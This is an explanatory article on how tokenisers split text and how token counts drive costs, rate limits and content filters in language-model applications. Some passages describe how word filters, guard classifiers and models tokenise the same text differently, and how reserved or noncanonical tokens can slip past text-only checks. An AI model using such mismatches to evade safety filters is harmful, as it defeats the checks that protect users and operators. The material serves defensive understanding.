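# Tokenisation and the security of language-model applications: token counts, costs and filters

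## How a tokeniser turns text into tokens

A language model works with numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. It then looks up each token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that gives every token a number. The model takes these numbers as input and produces more numbers, which the tokeniser converts back into text. Developers choose the vocabulary before training, and changing it later means retraining at least part of the model.

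The software around a model mostly works in units other than the model's tokens. A web form counts characters, and a word filter, which blocks or flags text containing listed words or patterns, compares strings. A guard classifier, a separate and usually small model that labels text as acceptable or not, often has its own tokeniser. Providers commonly charge by the token. Two texts with the same number of characters can have token counts that differ several-fold, and two texts that a person reads as the same can reach the model as different tokens. Rate limits, budgets, bills and filters can all fail because of this mismatch, and the failures are much easier to follow after splitting a text into tokens once by hand.

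### Why pieces of words

Words are the obvious unit for tokens, but no list of them can be complete. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, part of the documentation of a widely used model library, points out that *love*, *loving*, *loved* and *lovingly* would each need an entry. Any word missing from the list becomes a single "unknown" token, so the model can't tell unknown words apart. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) noted that translation models of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, while languages like German form new compounds freely. Of the 100 rare words they examined from their German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and there were a few loanwords and regular derivations. A competent translator could work out most of the 100 from their parts.

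Using single characters as tokens solves the unknown-word problem, because a short list of characters can spell any word. It also makes the sequence several times longer, so the model has more items to process and related words are further apart.

Subword tokenisation is a compromise between single characters and whole words. It keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into parts. When Sennrich and colleagues tried this on English-to-German translation, their best subword system scored 41.8% on rare words, by a measure that combines precision and recall. A word-level system that used a dictionary for words outside its vocabulary scored 36.8%. The word-level system did slightly better on words that were absent from the training text, 36.8% to 33.6%, but the subword system needed no dictionary.

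Researchers still disagree about whether models should read subwords or raw bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares the two and finds that subword models reach a lower prediction error for the same training compute, although byte models do better for the same number of parameters. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a finished 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8, to pure bytes. The converted model kept most of its ability and became better at operations on individual characters, but it ran at lower throughput. The improvement suggests a disadvantage of subwords, which is that a model that receives a whole word as one number does not receive its spelling and must have learned it some other way. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, doubt that bytes remove the design problem, because in their view bytes shift it onto the model,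 which must then discover words and word parts by itself. For now, nearly every model an application developer is likely to call reads subwords.

### Characters, bytes and the first cut

Computers store text as Unicode, a standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to every character. UTF-8, the usual way of encoding these code points, uses one to four bytes for each. An unaccented English letter takes one byte and é takes two. A character in the Ethiopic script, which is used to write Amharic, takes three, and most emoji take four.

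The same visible character can be stored in more than one way. Unicode can represent é as a single code point (two bytes) or as a plain e followed by a combining accent (two code points, three bytes), and the two look identical on a screen. Normalisation removes such differences by rewriting text into a standard form. One such form, NFC, joins a letter and its accent wherever a combined character exists. NFKC also replaces compatibility variants, so the full-width Latin letters common in Japanese text become ordinary ones. Some tokenisers also convert all text to lower case.

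Tokenisers differ in how much they normalise text. SentencePiece, a tokenisation library from Google, applies NFKC by default (Kudo and Richardson, *SentencePiece*, 2018). Hugging Face's *Components* lists normalisation as optional, and the company's tokeniser class for the Llama models does none. This difference matters when comparing text before and after tokenisation, because normalisation can destroy information. Decoding in SentencePiece is guaranteed to return the *normalised* text, but the user's original characters may be lost. According to Kudo and Richardson, NFKC can also give different results under different versions of Unicode, so SentencePiece stores the normalisation rules in the model file to make it behave the same way on every machine.

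Next, the tokeniser splits the text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation. The subword algorithm then works inside each chunk and never joins pieces across a boundary, partly to save space in the vocabulary. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues found that without such a rule their tokeniser added many variants of the same word to its vocabulary, such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They barred tokens from mixing letters with punctuation but allowed a space to attach to the word after it.

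Models differ in how they split text before tokenising it. According to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026), DeepSeek-3.2, gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 and 4, Mistral-3 and Qwen-3 all use regular expressions (search patterns), while Gemma 3 uses a simpler rule about space characters. The choice affects how many tokens a number takes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, report that Qwen3.8 puts every digit in its own token, whereas MiniMax-M3.1-Flash groups up to three. The year 2026 therefore takes four tokens in Qwen3.8 and can take as few as two in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. SentencePiece can skip this splitting stage and treat the space as an ordinary symbol, one reason being that Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words.

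### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in 1994 as a data compression method. It joins frequent neighbouring pieces, one pair at a time, and records the order of the joins. Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words, and the code in their paper includes a corpus small enough to work through by hand: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times.

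Training starts from single letters and counts every pair of neighbours. The pair e and s appears nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*, and so does the pair s and t. The pair w and e appears eight times, while l and o appear together seven times, as do o and w. The code breaks ties by taking the pair it encountered first, so it merges e and s into the new token *es* and then counts again.

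| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w · l o w e r · n e w es t · w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w · l o w e r · n e w est · w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w · lo w e r · n e w est · w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low · low e r · n e w est · w i d est |

(The original code also places a mark at the end of each word. With the mark, the third merge would join it to *est*. The arithmetic is easier to follow without it.)

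Each merge changes the pair counts used to choose the next one. The pair w and e, third in the first count, drops from eight to two after the merge that creates *es*, because the e in *newest* is now part of that token. A vocabulary therefore depends on both its corpus and the sequence of merges, including how ties are broken. If the code had merged s and t first, it would still have produced *est*, but the vocabulary would contain *st* instead of *es*.

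The corpus uses ten different letters, so four merges give a vocabulary of fourteen tokens. The number of merges is the only setting the designer has to choose. After four merges, *newest*, the most common word in the corpus, still takes four tokens (n, e, w, est), and three more merges would turn it into one. Real vocabularies are much larger. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, Llama 3.1 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,144. A larger vocabulary generally makes sequences shorter but requires a larger table of parameters inside the model.

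To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into letters and replays the merges in the order it learned them. The word *lowest* appears nowhere in the corpus. It goes through these steps:

1. l o w e s t
2. l o w es t (after merge 1)
3. l o w est (after merge 2)
4. lo w est (after merge 3)
5. low est (after merge 4)

The result is two tokens, *low* and *est*, which both happen to be sensible parts of the word. Adding one space, to make *lo west*, changes both the number of tokens and the pieces themselves. The first cut separates *lo* from *west*, and no merge can join characters across that split. The first chunk becomes the single token *lo*. The second goes from w e s t to w es t and then to w est, and stops there. That makes three tokens, *lo*, *w* and *est*, of which only *est* was in the earlier result.

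The toy tokeniser splits text at spaces and then discards them, so its output doesn't show where they were. Kudo and Richardson make the same complaint about older tools, which could not restore the spacing of "Hello world." from its pieces. Current tokenisers keep the space. SentencePiece replaces it with a visible mark that it treats as an ordinary symbol, and tokenisers descended from GPT-2's attach it to the front of the following word. In Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), the text "Hello world" becomes the tokens "Hello" and " world", with the space included in the second. A word at the start of a text therefore usually has a different number from the same word after a space.

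### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece is the method used by BERT, Google's language model for reading and classifying text, and by relatives such as DistilBERT and Electra. Like BPE, it builds its vocabulary by joining pairs from the bottom up, but BPE picks the pair with the highest count. WordPiece, as Hugging Face describes it, divides each pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts, which favours pieces that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. In Sennrich's corpus, the pair e and s occurs nine times, but e occurs 17 times and s nine times, so the pair scores 9 / (17 × 9), or about 0.06. The letters i and d each occur three times, always together, so they score 3 / (3 × 3), or about 0.33. WordPiece would therefore begin by joining i and d, whereas BPE joins e and s first.

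WordPiece encodes a word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches from the left, then the longest that matches what remains, and so on. Pieces from inside a word carry the prefix ##. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *johanson*, which becomes *johan* and *##son*. BPE often arrives at the same pieces, but it replays merges in order instead of looking for the longest match. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, splits *Thing* into *T* and *hing* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*), even though *Th* and *ing* are both in the vocabulary and a longest-match rule would not choose *T* over *Th*.

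If WordPiece's matching gets stuck anywhere in a word, the tokeniser discards the pieces it has found and replaces the entire word with one unknown token. A single character can therefore make a classifier from the BERT family lose a whole word. Song and colleagues show this with an invented vocabulary that includes *a*, *##b*, *##c* and *##dz*. The string *abcdz* splits into those four pieces, but *abcd* becomes unknown because no entry covers the final *d*.

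Unigram works from the other direction. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, starts with a vocabulary that is much too large and shrinks it. Every token gets a probability, and the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Adjust the token probabilities until they fit the training text as well as possible.
2. Work out, for each token, how much worse the fit would become without it.
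3. Keep the most useful tokens, 80% of them for instance, and drop the rest.

Single characters always stay in the vocabulary so that every word in the training text can still be spelled. The cycle repeats until the vocabulary shrinks to the intended size.

To encode a word, Unigram compares all the possible ways to split it and picks the most probable. In an invented example for the word *lowest*, *low* has probability 0.05, *est* 0.06, *lo* 0.02 and *w* 0.03. Then *low* + *est* scores 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003, and *lo* + *w* + *est* scores 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.000036. The first split is more than eighty times as probable. Each additional token multiplies the score by another number below one, so Unigram tends to choose splits with few, common tokens.

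Unigram assigns a probability to every split, so it can also draw one at random. Kudo used this to add noise during training, and a translation model trained on the same sentence split in several ways became more robust. One of his tables gives five different token ID sequences for "Hello World", ranging from three to six IDs, all from the same vocabulary.

Most large models that generate text use BPE. Hugging Face lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 as examples, and Vieira and colleagues add the GPT series up to GPT-4o, Mistral's models, OLMo and the first two generations of Claude. T5, BigBird and Pegasus use Unigram, and Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* adds ALBERT, mBART and XLNet. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes BPE's lead to very fast implementations and the influence of early open models, and says Unigram is rare because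 implementing it is harder and takes more resources. Neither explanation has much to do with which method splits text better. A guard classifier descended from BERT splits text by longest match, while the model it protects almost certainly applies BPE merges, so the two can split the same sentence differently.

### Byte-level vocabularies

The toy tokeniser has no entry for the letter a or for any emoji, but a real tokeniser must accept whatever users type. Radford and colleagues solved this by running BPE on UTF-8 bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, and every text is a sequence of bytes, so 256 base tokens cover any input in any script. They put the alternative, listing every Unicode character, at more than 130,000 entries before the first merge, when typical vocabularies of the day held 32,000 to 64,000 tokens in total. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are the 256 byte tokens, 50,000 tokens made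 by merges, and one token that marks the end of a text. SentencePiece tokenisers can get the same coverage by starting from characters and using byte tokens for any character the vocabulary lacks.

A byte-level tokeniser can encode any character, but it uses more tokens for some than for others. Merges will have joined a character's bytes into one token, perhaps together with its neighbours, if the character appeared often enough in the training text. Otherwise its bytes remain split across several tokens. The Amharic greeting ሰላም has three characters of three bytes each, so a vocabulary with no merges for the script uses nine tokens for it. Merges that cover part of a character reduce that number only somewhat. The English "Hello" is a single token in many vocabularies.

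Zhang and colleagues measured how often characters break up like this. They ran 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages through three current tokenisers and counted the tokens that were single bytes of a split character. With Qwen3.8, the share of such tokens was 0.003% in Russian, 0.44% in Chinese web text, 1.3% in Korean and 45% in Amharic. These differences come from the tokeniser's vocabulary, not from the languages themselves. On the same Hebrew sample, the share was 0.22% with Qwen3.8, 12% with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 44% with MiniCPM5-2B. In languages that the vocabulary covers well, the splits come from rare characters and symbols. Uncommon Chinese characters cause most of the splits in Chinese text, emoji are a frequent cause in chat logs, and mathematical symbols and leftovers from old fonts cause them in mathematics.

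Single-byte tokens are common in ordinary text, so a high share of them is not in itself a sign of strange input. With Qwen3.8, they make up 18% of English web text and 31% of code, because digits and most punctuation marks are single bytes. A monitor for broken-up characters has to count only single-byte tokens with values of 128 or above, which UTF-8 uses only for characters outside the basic English set.

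### Token numbers and decoding

Once the pieces are final, the tokeniser replaces each with its number. In Hugging Face's "Hello world" example, the numbers are 9906 and 1917. Each number is a position in that tokeniser's vocabulary file, so the same two numbers would stand for unrelated text under another tokeniser. The tokeniser may then add tokens that the user never typed. An example on the same page adds one number before the pair and another after it, which turns two tokens into four.

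Those additions are reserved tokens, which have control functions such as marking who is speaking or where a text ends. Ordinary text should never produce them. Chat software puts them around each message, and if an application lets a user's text turn into reserved tokens, that user can imitate the software's control marks.

Decoding is much simpler than encoding. The tokeniser looks up the bytes for each token number, joins them and reads the result as UTF-8, without replaying merges or checking rules. A token that holds only one byte of a three-byte character is unreadable until the other two bytes arrive. Software that displays or filters a model's output token by token therefore has to wait until the character is complete.

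### Canonical and noncanonical tokenisation

Encoding and decoding are not mirror images. BPE always gives the same tokens for the same text, but many different token sequences decode to that text. The canonical tokenisation is the one sequence that the tokeniser itself produces. Any other sequence that decodes to the same text is noncanonical. Write E for the encoder, D for the decoder and z for a sequence of tokens. Then z is noncanonical when

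z ≠ E(D(z)).

*FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition in this form. Vieira and colleagues call the corresponding check the round-trip test, which decodes the sequence, encodes the text again and compares the two sequences.

The toy tokeniser drops spaces, so this example uses only single words. The sequence [low, est] decodes to *lowest*, and encoding *lowest* gives [low, est] again, so the sequence is canonical. The sequence [lo, w, est] also decodes to *lowest*, because decoding only joins the pieces, but encoding *lowest* gives [low, est]. This makes [lo, w, est] noncanonical, and it uses three tokens for a word that needs two. The restriction to single words is necessary because the toy tokeniser also produces [lo, w, est] when it encodes *lo west*. Vieira and colleagues exclude such cases from the start by requiring that decoding an encoded text always return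 the original text.

The number of possible token sequences grows quickly with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of fourteen tokens, there are three ways to build *low* (low, lo + w, l + o + w) and three ways to build *est*, which makes nine sequences for *lowest*, eight of them noncanonical. Writing the word twice without a space gives 81. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes the same exponential growth for real vocabularies, and Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of sequences for "Hello, world" in their vocabulary. Noncanonical sequences are usually longer than the canonical one, but not always. GPT-2's tokeniser splits *Thinging* into three tokens (*T*, *hing* and *ing*) instead of two (*Th* and *inging*), because BPE follows its merge order even when a shorter sequence exists.

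When a request arrives as text, the provider's tokeniser encodes it and the model receives the canonical sequence. A noncanonical sequence can arise if an interface accepts token numbers directly, which lets the caller choose the pieces. The model may also generate one, because it picks tokens one at a time and nothing in that procedure enforces the merge order. Vieira and colleagues point out that standard models give every noncanonical sequence some probability, usually a small one, even though their training text contained none. (Models trained with Kudo's random splits are an exception, since their training deliberately included such sequences.) A noncanonical sequence decodes to exactly the same text as the canonical one, so a check that reads only the text cannot detect the difference, even though the token count changes.

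### Who reads what

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, observe that a text has a fixed number of bytes, but its number of tokens depends on the tokeniser. A typical application contains at least two tokenisers and several components that don't use one. The table shows how such an application processes *lowest* and *lo west*. The model uses the toy BPE tokeniser, the word filter has *lowest* on its list, and the guard classifier uses a WordPiece vocabulary that includes *low*, *lo*, *west* and *##est*.

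| Part of the application | What it reads | *lowest* | *lo west* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length check | characters | 6 | 7 |
| Word filter | strings | match | no match |
| Guard classifier | its own tokens | low, ##est | lo, west |
| Model | its tokens | low, est | lo, w, est |
| Invoice | a token count | 2 | 3 |

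## Why token counts and character counts diverge

Adding a space to *lowest* to make *lo west* lengthens the text by a sixth but raises the toy tokeniser's count by half. With real tokenisers, the ratio of characters to tokens also varies, depending on the language, the kind of text and the tokeniser used. It can also change when a company releases a new model.

### Measuring the difference

Characters per token is the length of a text in characters divided by its number of tokens, so a higher figure means fewer tokens for a text of a given length. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico uses the sentence "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." It has 52 characters, and GPT-4's tokeniser splits it into 13 tokens, one for each of the eleven words and one for each punctuation mark. That is four characters per token, the usual rule of thumb for English.

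Tokens per word, which researchers call fertility, is about 1.2 for the same sentence. It is a poor measure for comparing languages because one word in one language can need several in another. The Finnish word *talossani*, for example, means "in my house". Chinese and Japanese also don't mark word boundaries.

To compare the cost of saying the same thing in two languages, researchers use the token premium: how many times more tokens one language needs than another for the same content. The other language is nearly always English. The premium is the product of two ratios:

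premium = (characters in the translation ÷ characters in the English) × (English characters per token ÷ the translation's characters per token)

A translation's token premium is its token count divided by that of the English original. It depends on how many characters the language needs to express the same content and how many characters the tokeniser fits into each token. Suppose an English text has 400 characters at four per token, and its Chinese translation has 125 characters at 1.25 per token. Both take 100 tokens, so the premium is 1, even though the Chinese text has less than a third as many characters per token. A low number of characters per token therefore does not by itself show that a language needs more tokens than English for the same content.

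The premium can also mislead because its baseline is the same tokeniser's count for English. If a tokeniser is changed to split English into smaller pieces, the premium for every other language falls, even though none of them becomes cheaper.

### Languages and scripts

In September 2026 CLEAR, a research alliance that studies how fairly AI treats different languages, published token counts for one sentence, which took 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam (twice as many) and 78 in Amharic (six times as many). According to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, counts differed by a factor of at least 1.5 even among the 20 languages most used online. Across 200 languages, counts in one model differed by a factor of up to 17.

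One sentence is a small sample, but longer texts give a similar result for Amharic. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages, through seven tokenisers from 2023 and 2024. The Amharic premium reached 10 on older tokenisers and was still 6.8 on the newest commercial one. Camara corrected for unknown tokens, which can make a language's token count look too low because one of them may replace a whole word.

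Much of the Amharic premium comes from characters that the vocabulary leaves as separate bytes. A language can avoid a high premium without having many speakers. CLEAR gives the example of Asturian, a small language of northern Spain that is missing from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training. Asturian still does fairly well because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other Romance languages that the archive covers. Camara found something similar with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, which lowered the premium for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South compared with every global tokeniser in the test. The reduction was about 24% for Guarani and Quechua, which are not related to Portuguese. Some of that reduction may come from the English baseline, since a Portuguese vocabulary presumably also cuts English into smaller pieces.

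The Latin alphabet lowers the premium, but not to 1. In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) sent the same 3,000 sentences of news and encyclopedic text through twelve current models from nine companies and recorded the number of tokens billed for each model. On the encyclopedic text, the Swedish premium ranged from 1.32 with Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.68 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the Finnish premium from 1.56 with GPT-6.1 to 2.00 with Kimi. Claude had a Finnish premium of 1.75, despite having the lowest premium for Swedish.

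Silfverström also recorded the length of the translations, which makes it possible to separate the two ratios in the formula. The Swedish and Norwegian texts were within 0.2% of the length of the English, so their premium comes entirely from the tokeniser. The Danish text was 3% longer than the English, and the Finnish 6% longer. On GPT-6.1, dividing the Danish premium of 1.39 by 1.03 gives 1.35, the same as for Swedish and Norwegian. Dividing the Finnish premium of 1.56 by 1.06 gives 1.47, which is still higher. The tokeniser therefore splits Finnish into smaller pieces than the other three languages, probably because the many Finnish word endings produce more distinct forms than a shared vocabulary can hold.

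The contents of the vocabulary explain a lot of this. *Meeting* is one token in GPT-6.1's vocabulary, while the Swedish *mötet* takes two, *mö* and *tet*. Mistral Large 4 comes from a French company, but its Swedish premium is 1.41, slightly above the American models'. Its vocabulary has about 50% more entries with French letters such as é and ç than OpenAI's, though only about as many with å, ä or ö. Viking, an open model from 2024 built for Nordic text, has almost ten times as many entries with å, ä or ö and needs only about 5% more tokens for Swedish than for English.

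A premium makes answers slower as well as more expensive. Models write one token at a time, so an answer with a premium of 2 takes roughly twice as long to produce. A premium also reduces how much text fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. At Camara's figure of 6.8, a 100,000-token window filled with Amharic holds about as much content as 14,700 tokens of English. An Indian investor quoted by IT之家 gave the example of a tutoring application, which has to remember a pupil's earlier mistakes and explanations. If that history fills the window sooner in one language, pupils who use that language get worse teaching.

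Models may also answer less accurately in languages that need more tokens per word. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on exam questions in 16 African languages and five subjects. They could compute tokens per word for ten models, and more tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject. This doesn't prove that the tokeniser caused the errors, because a language that was scarce in the tokeniser's training text was probably scarce in the model's too, and that alone would lower its scores.

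### Why a bigger vocabulary is not enough

English dominates the training text and so gets most of the vocabulary, but this does not fully explain premiums. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), researchers trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on only one of 97 languages, and varied the algorithm, the vocabulary size and the amount of training text. Premiums still varied widely between languages when the vocabulary size and amount of text were the same and the content was comparable.

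Increasing the vocabulary size for every language did not remove the differences. Choosing a separate size for each language reduced them, and so did letting merges cross spaces. If merges cannot cross spaces, a text needs at least one token per word, however large the vocabulary. The train-ticket sentence had already reached that limit. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens and GPT-5's has 200,019, but both tokenisers produce 13 tokens for the sentence. Text in a language with long, variable words is still far from the limit, so a larger vocabulary can reduce its token count more.

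These results are consistent with Silfverström's. Swedish and English are closely related and their translations are equally long, so a large enough vocabulary for Swedish removes nearly all of the difference. Some of it would remain for less similar languages. Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language is also hard in a commercial model, which uses a single vocabulary for all its users.

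### Code, random strings and images

Text in one language varies too. Playcode, an app-building service that offers models from several companies, counted the same 16 texts with different vendors' tokenisers and last updated the results in September 2026. Dividing the length of each sample by its token count gives the characters per token. (The GPT column mostly works back from Playcode's rounded ratios, so its last digit is approximate.)

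| Sample | Characters | Claude, older tokeniser | Claude, newer tokeniser | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 2,115 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| TypeScript | 2,888 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| JavaScript | 1,933 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Rust | 2,924 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| HTML page | 3,195 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Python | 2,251 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Chinese prose | 379 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Code has fewer characters per token than English prose in every column. It is full of brackets, operators and line breaks, which the first cut usually separates from the letters around them. Programmers also invent names that are too rare to have their own tokens. The figures come from only one sample of each kind and would change with another file, but the rule of four characters per token is clearly unsafe outside English prose. It gives 722 tokens for the TypeScript file, where Claude's newer tokeniser produces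 1,178, and 95 for the Chinese sample, where the same tokeniser produces 433.

Random strings take even more tokens per character, because merges are based on characters that often appear together, and random strings contain few of those combinations. The toy tokeniser encodes *lowest* as two tokens, but *tolsew*, which has the same six letters, takes six because it contains none of the learned pairs. Passwords, session keys and file fingerprints are more like *tolsew* than *lowest*. The token count of a long number depends on the tokeniser's rule for digits. A 20-digit reference number takes 20 tokens in Qwen3.8 and can take as few as seven in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash.

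Encoded data takes more tokens than the original text because it is longer and has fewer characters per token. Base64, which is often used to send binary data as text, turns every three bytes into four characters, so *lowest* becomes *bG93ZXN0*. An English text of 3,000 characters becomes 4,000 characters in Base64. If a tokeniser averages four characters per token on the English and two on the Base64, the count rises from 750 tokens to 2,000. Some defences treat few characters per token as a sign of strange input, but ordinary Chinese and Amharic also have few characters per token.

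Every token in a byte-level vocabulary stands for at least one byte, so a text can't take more tokens than it has bytes in UTF-8, apart from reserved tokens and any characters that normalisation adds. The limit is one token per character for plain English letters and four for most emoji.

Images have no characters, so an application that limits messages by character count would count any image as zero. The text tokeniser doesn't process images, and their token count depends mostly on their dimensions in pixels and the highest resolution the model accepts. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, tried a screenshot of 3,456 by 2,234 pixels and got 1,578 tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4,744 with Opus 4.7. The threefold increase came entirely from the newer model's higher resolution limit. An image of 682 by 318 pixels took 310 tokens with one model and 314 with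 the other.

### When the tokeniser changes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a new tokeniser and the same prices as Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The company said the new tokeniser improved how the model processes text, but would produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before from the same input, depending on the content.

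Willison compared the old and new tokenisers on the system prompt for Opus 4.7 (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The old tokeniser produced 5,039 tokens and the new one 7,335, which is 1.46 times as many. At $5 per million tokens, sending that prompt 100,000 times costs about $2,520 with the old tokeniser and $3,668 with the new one.

Other measurements also exceeded Anthropic's upper figure. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that the developer Abhishek Ray found 1.325 times as many tokens on average for real content from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 1.47 times as many for technical documentation. Playcode compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 and found increases of 15% for an HTML page, 31% for TypeScript, 34% for English prose and 39% for its own system prompt, while its Chinese sample fell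 from 435 tokens to 433. Anthropic's range fits a mixture of content but is too low for long English instructions, which many applications send with every request.

The Chinese result also shows how a premium can fall without anyone saving money. If other texts behave like Playcode's samples, English needs about a third more tokens than before and Chinese needs the same number. The Chinese premium then falls by about a quarter, but users writing in Chinese pay the same as before.

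Higher token counts did not raise bills by the same percentage. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville describes how OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, compared more than a million requests from users who had moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. OpenRouter keeps its own count for every request, with one token for every four basic English characters and one for each other character. This count doesn't depend on the model, so a jump in Anthropic's count relative to OpenRouter's suggests that the new tokeniser is the cause.

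| Prompt size (OpenRouter's count) | Extra tokens, same text | Share of extra prompt tokens in the cache | Change in median reply length | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | n/a | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 42% | 56% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 34% | 9% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 32% | 64% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 32% | 77% | +19% | +11.9% |
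| Over 128,000 | 33% | 93% | +26% | +15.3% |

Costs rose by 12% to 27% for all but the shortest prompts. Caching accounts for much of the difference between the rise in tokens and the rise in costs. A provider can store the processed form of a prompt's opening and charge 90% less for that part when a later request begins the same way, so extra cached tokens add little to the bill.

They do still add something. In the longest prompts, the average request had 108,559 extra tokens, of which 100,410 were in the cache. At $0.50 per million those cost about 5.0 cents, while the 8,149 tokens outside the cache cost about 4.1 cents at the full rate. More than half of the extra input cost therefore came from tokens that the cache had "absorbed". Without caching, all the extra tokens together would have cost about 54 cents. (This leaves out any charge for writing to the cache.)

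Short prompts became slightly cheaper because the median reply shrank from 302 tokens to 114 by OpenRouter's count. This saving came from a change in how the model answers, so an application that needs long answers to short questions may not get it. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* found an average increase of 17% among 17,000 Claude Code users who made the same switch, after adjusting for differences between developers and their work. That falls within OpenRouter's range for longer prompts.

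OpenRouter's own count is nearly the same as the four-character rule, so its data also show how well that rule works on real traffic. Depending on prompt size, Opus 4.6 used 1.00 to 1.30 times as many tokens as the rule predicted, and Opus 4.7 used 1.41 to 1.73 times as many. If an application estimated tokens this way, for example to enforce a rate limit, its estimates became much less accurate with Opus 4.7, even though its code had not changed.

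A change of tokeniser can also make a price cut smaller than it looks. Claude Sonnet 5 launched at $2 per million input tokens, a third less than the $3 for Sonnet 4.6, but it uses the newer tokeniser. If a typical coding request takes 32% more tokens, as Playcode estimates, the same input costs only 12% less.

### The same file at different vendors

Playcode's TypeScript file takes 681 tokens with OpenAI's tokeniser and 1,178 with Anthropic's newer one, 1.73 times as many. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 both list input at $5 per million tokens, but sending the file a thousand times costs $3.41 with GPT-5.5 and $5.89 with Opus 5. Playcode estimates that a typical coding request takes 1.50 times as many tokens with Anthropic's tokeniser, which would make Opus 5's $5 list price equivalent to $7.50 per million OpenAI tokens.

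TypeScript gives the widest gap mainly because OpenAI's tokeniser is unusually efficient on it. It encodes 4.2 characters per token on TypeScript and 3.5 on Rust, while Claude's figures for the two languages are similar. Playcode suspects that OpenAI's training text included a lot of web code, so that common compound names became single tokens. The vendors rank differently on Chinese. The Chinese prose sample takes 256 tokens with Google's Gemini Flash models, 300 with OpenAI's and 433 with Anthropic's, whereas Gemini needs 16% more tokens than OpenAI for the TypeScript file.

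Premiums therefore can't show which vendor is cheapest for a language. In Silfverström's data, Claude Opus 5.5 has a slightly lower Swedish premium than GPT-6.1 (1.32 against 1.35). But suppose Opus 5.5 produces 1.40 times as many tokens as OpenAI's tokeniser for English prose, as Opus 5 does, and GPT-6.1 has kept its predecessors' tokeniser. A Swedish text would then take about 37% more tokens with Claude (1.40 × 1.32 ÷ 1.35 = 1.37), and Claude's premium would be lower only because its English count is higher.

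A developer can test whether two models share a tokeniser without seeing either vocabulary. Each provider adds tokens to a request, so a single count includes more than the text. Playcode counted the tokens for a long text and a short one and subtracted, which cancels the added tokens. The counts were 3,306 and 115 for Claude Fable 5, and 3,308 and 117 for Fable 5.1. Both differences are 3,191, so the two extra tokens in each Fable 5.1 count come from what the provider adds. The difference was also 3,191 for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but 2,541 for Opus 4.6, which uses the older tokeniser.

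By early September 2026, Playcode had matched GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to the same public OpenAI vocabulary, o200k_base, and found identical token counts for Gemini 3, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash. Prices per input token are directly comparable within each group, but the cost of a finished task also depends on the length of the answer, which can vary greatly between models with the same tokeniser. On the same drawing task, Fable 5 produced 42,560 output tokens and Fable 5.1 produced 99,072.

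## Rate limits, quotas and length caps

A limit on the number of requests treats a one-line question and a drawing task that produces 99,072 output tokens as equals, so it puts no ceiling on cost. The cost of a request depends on how many tokens it contains and how many the model writes in reply. An application can work out the worst case before it sends anything:

worst-case cost = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

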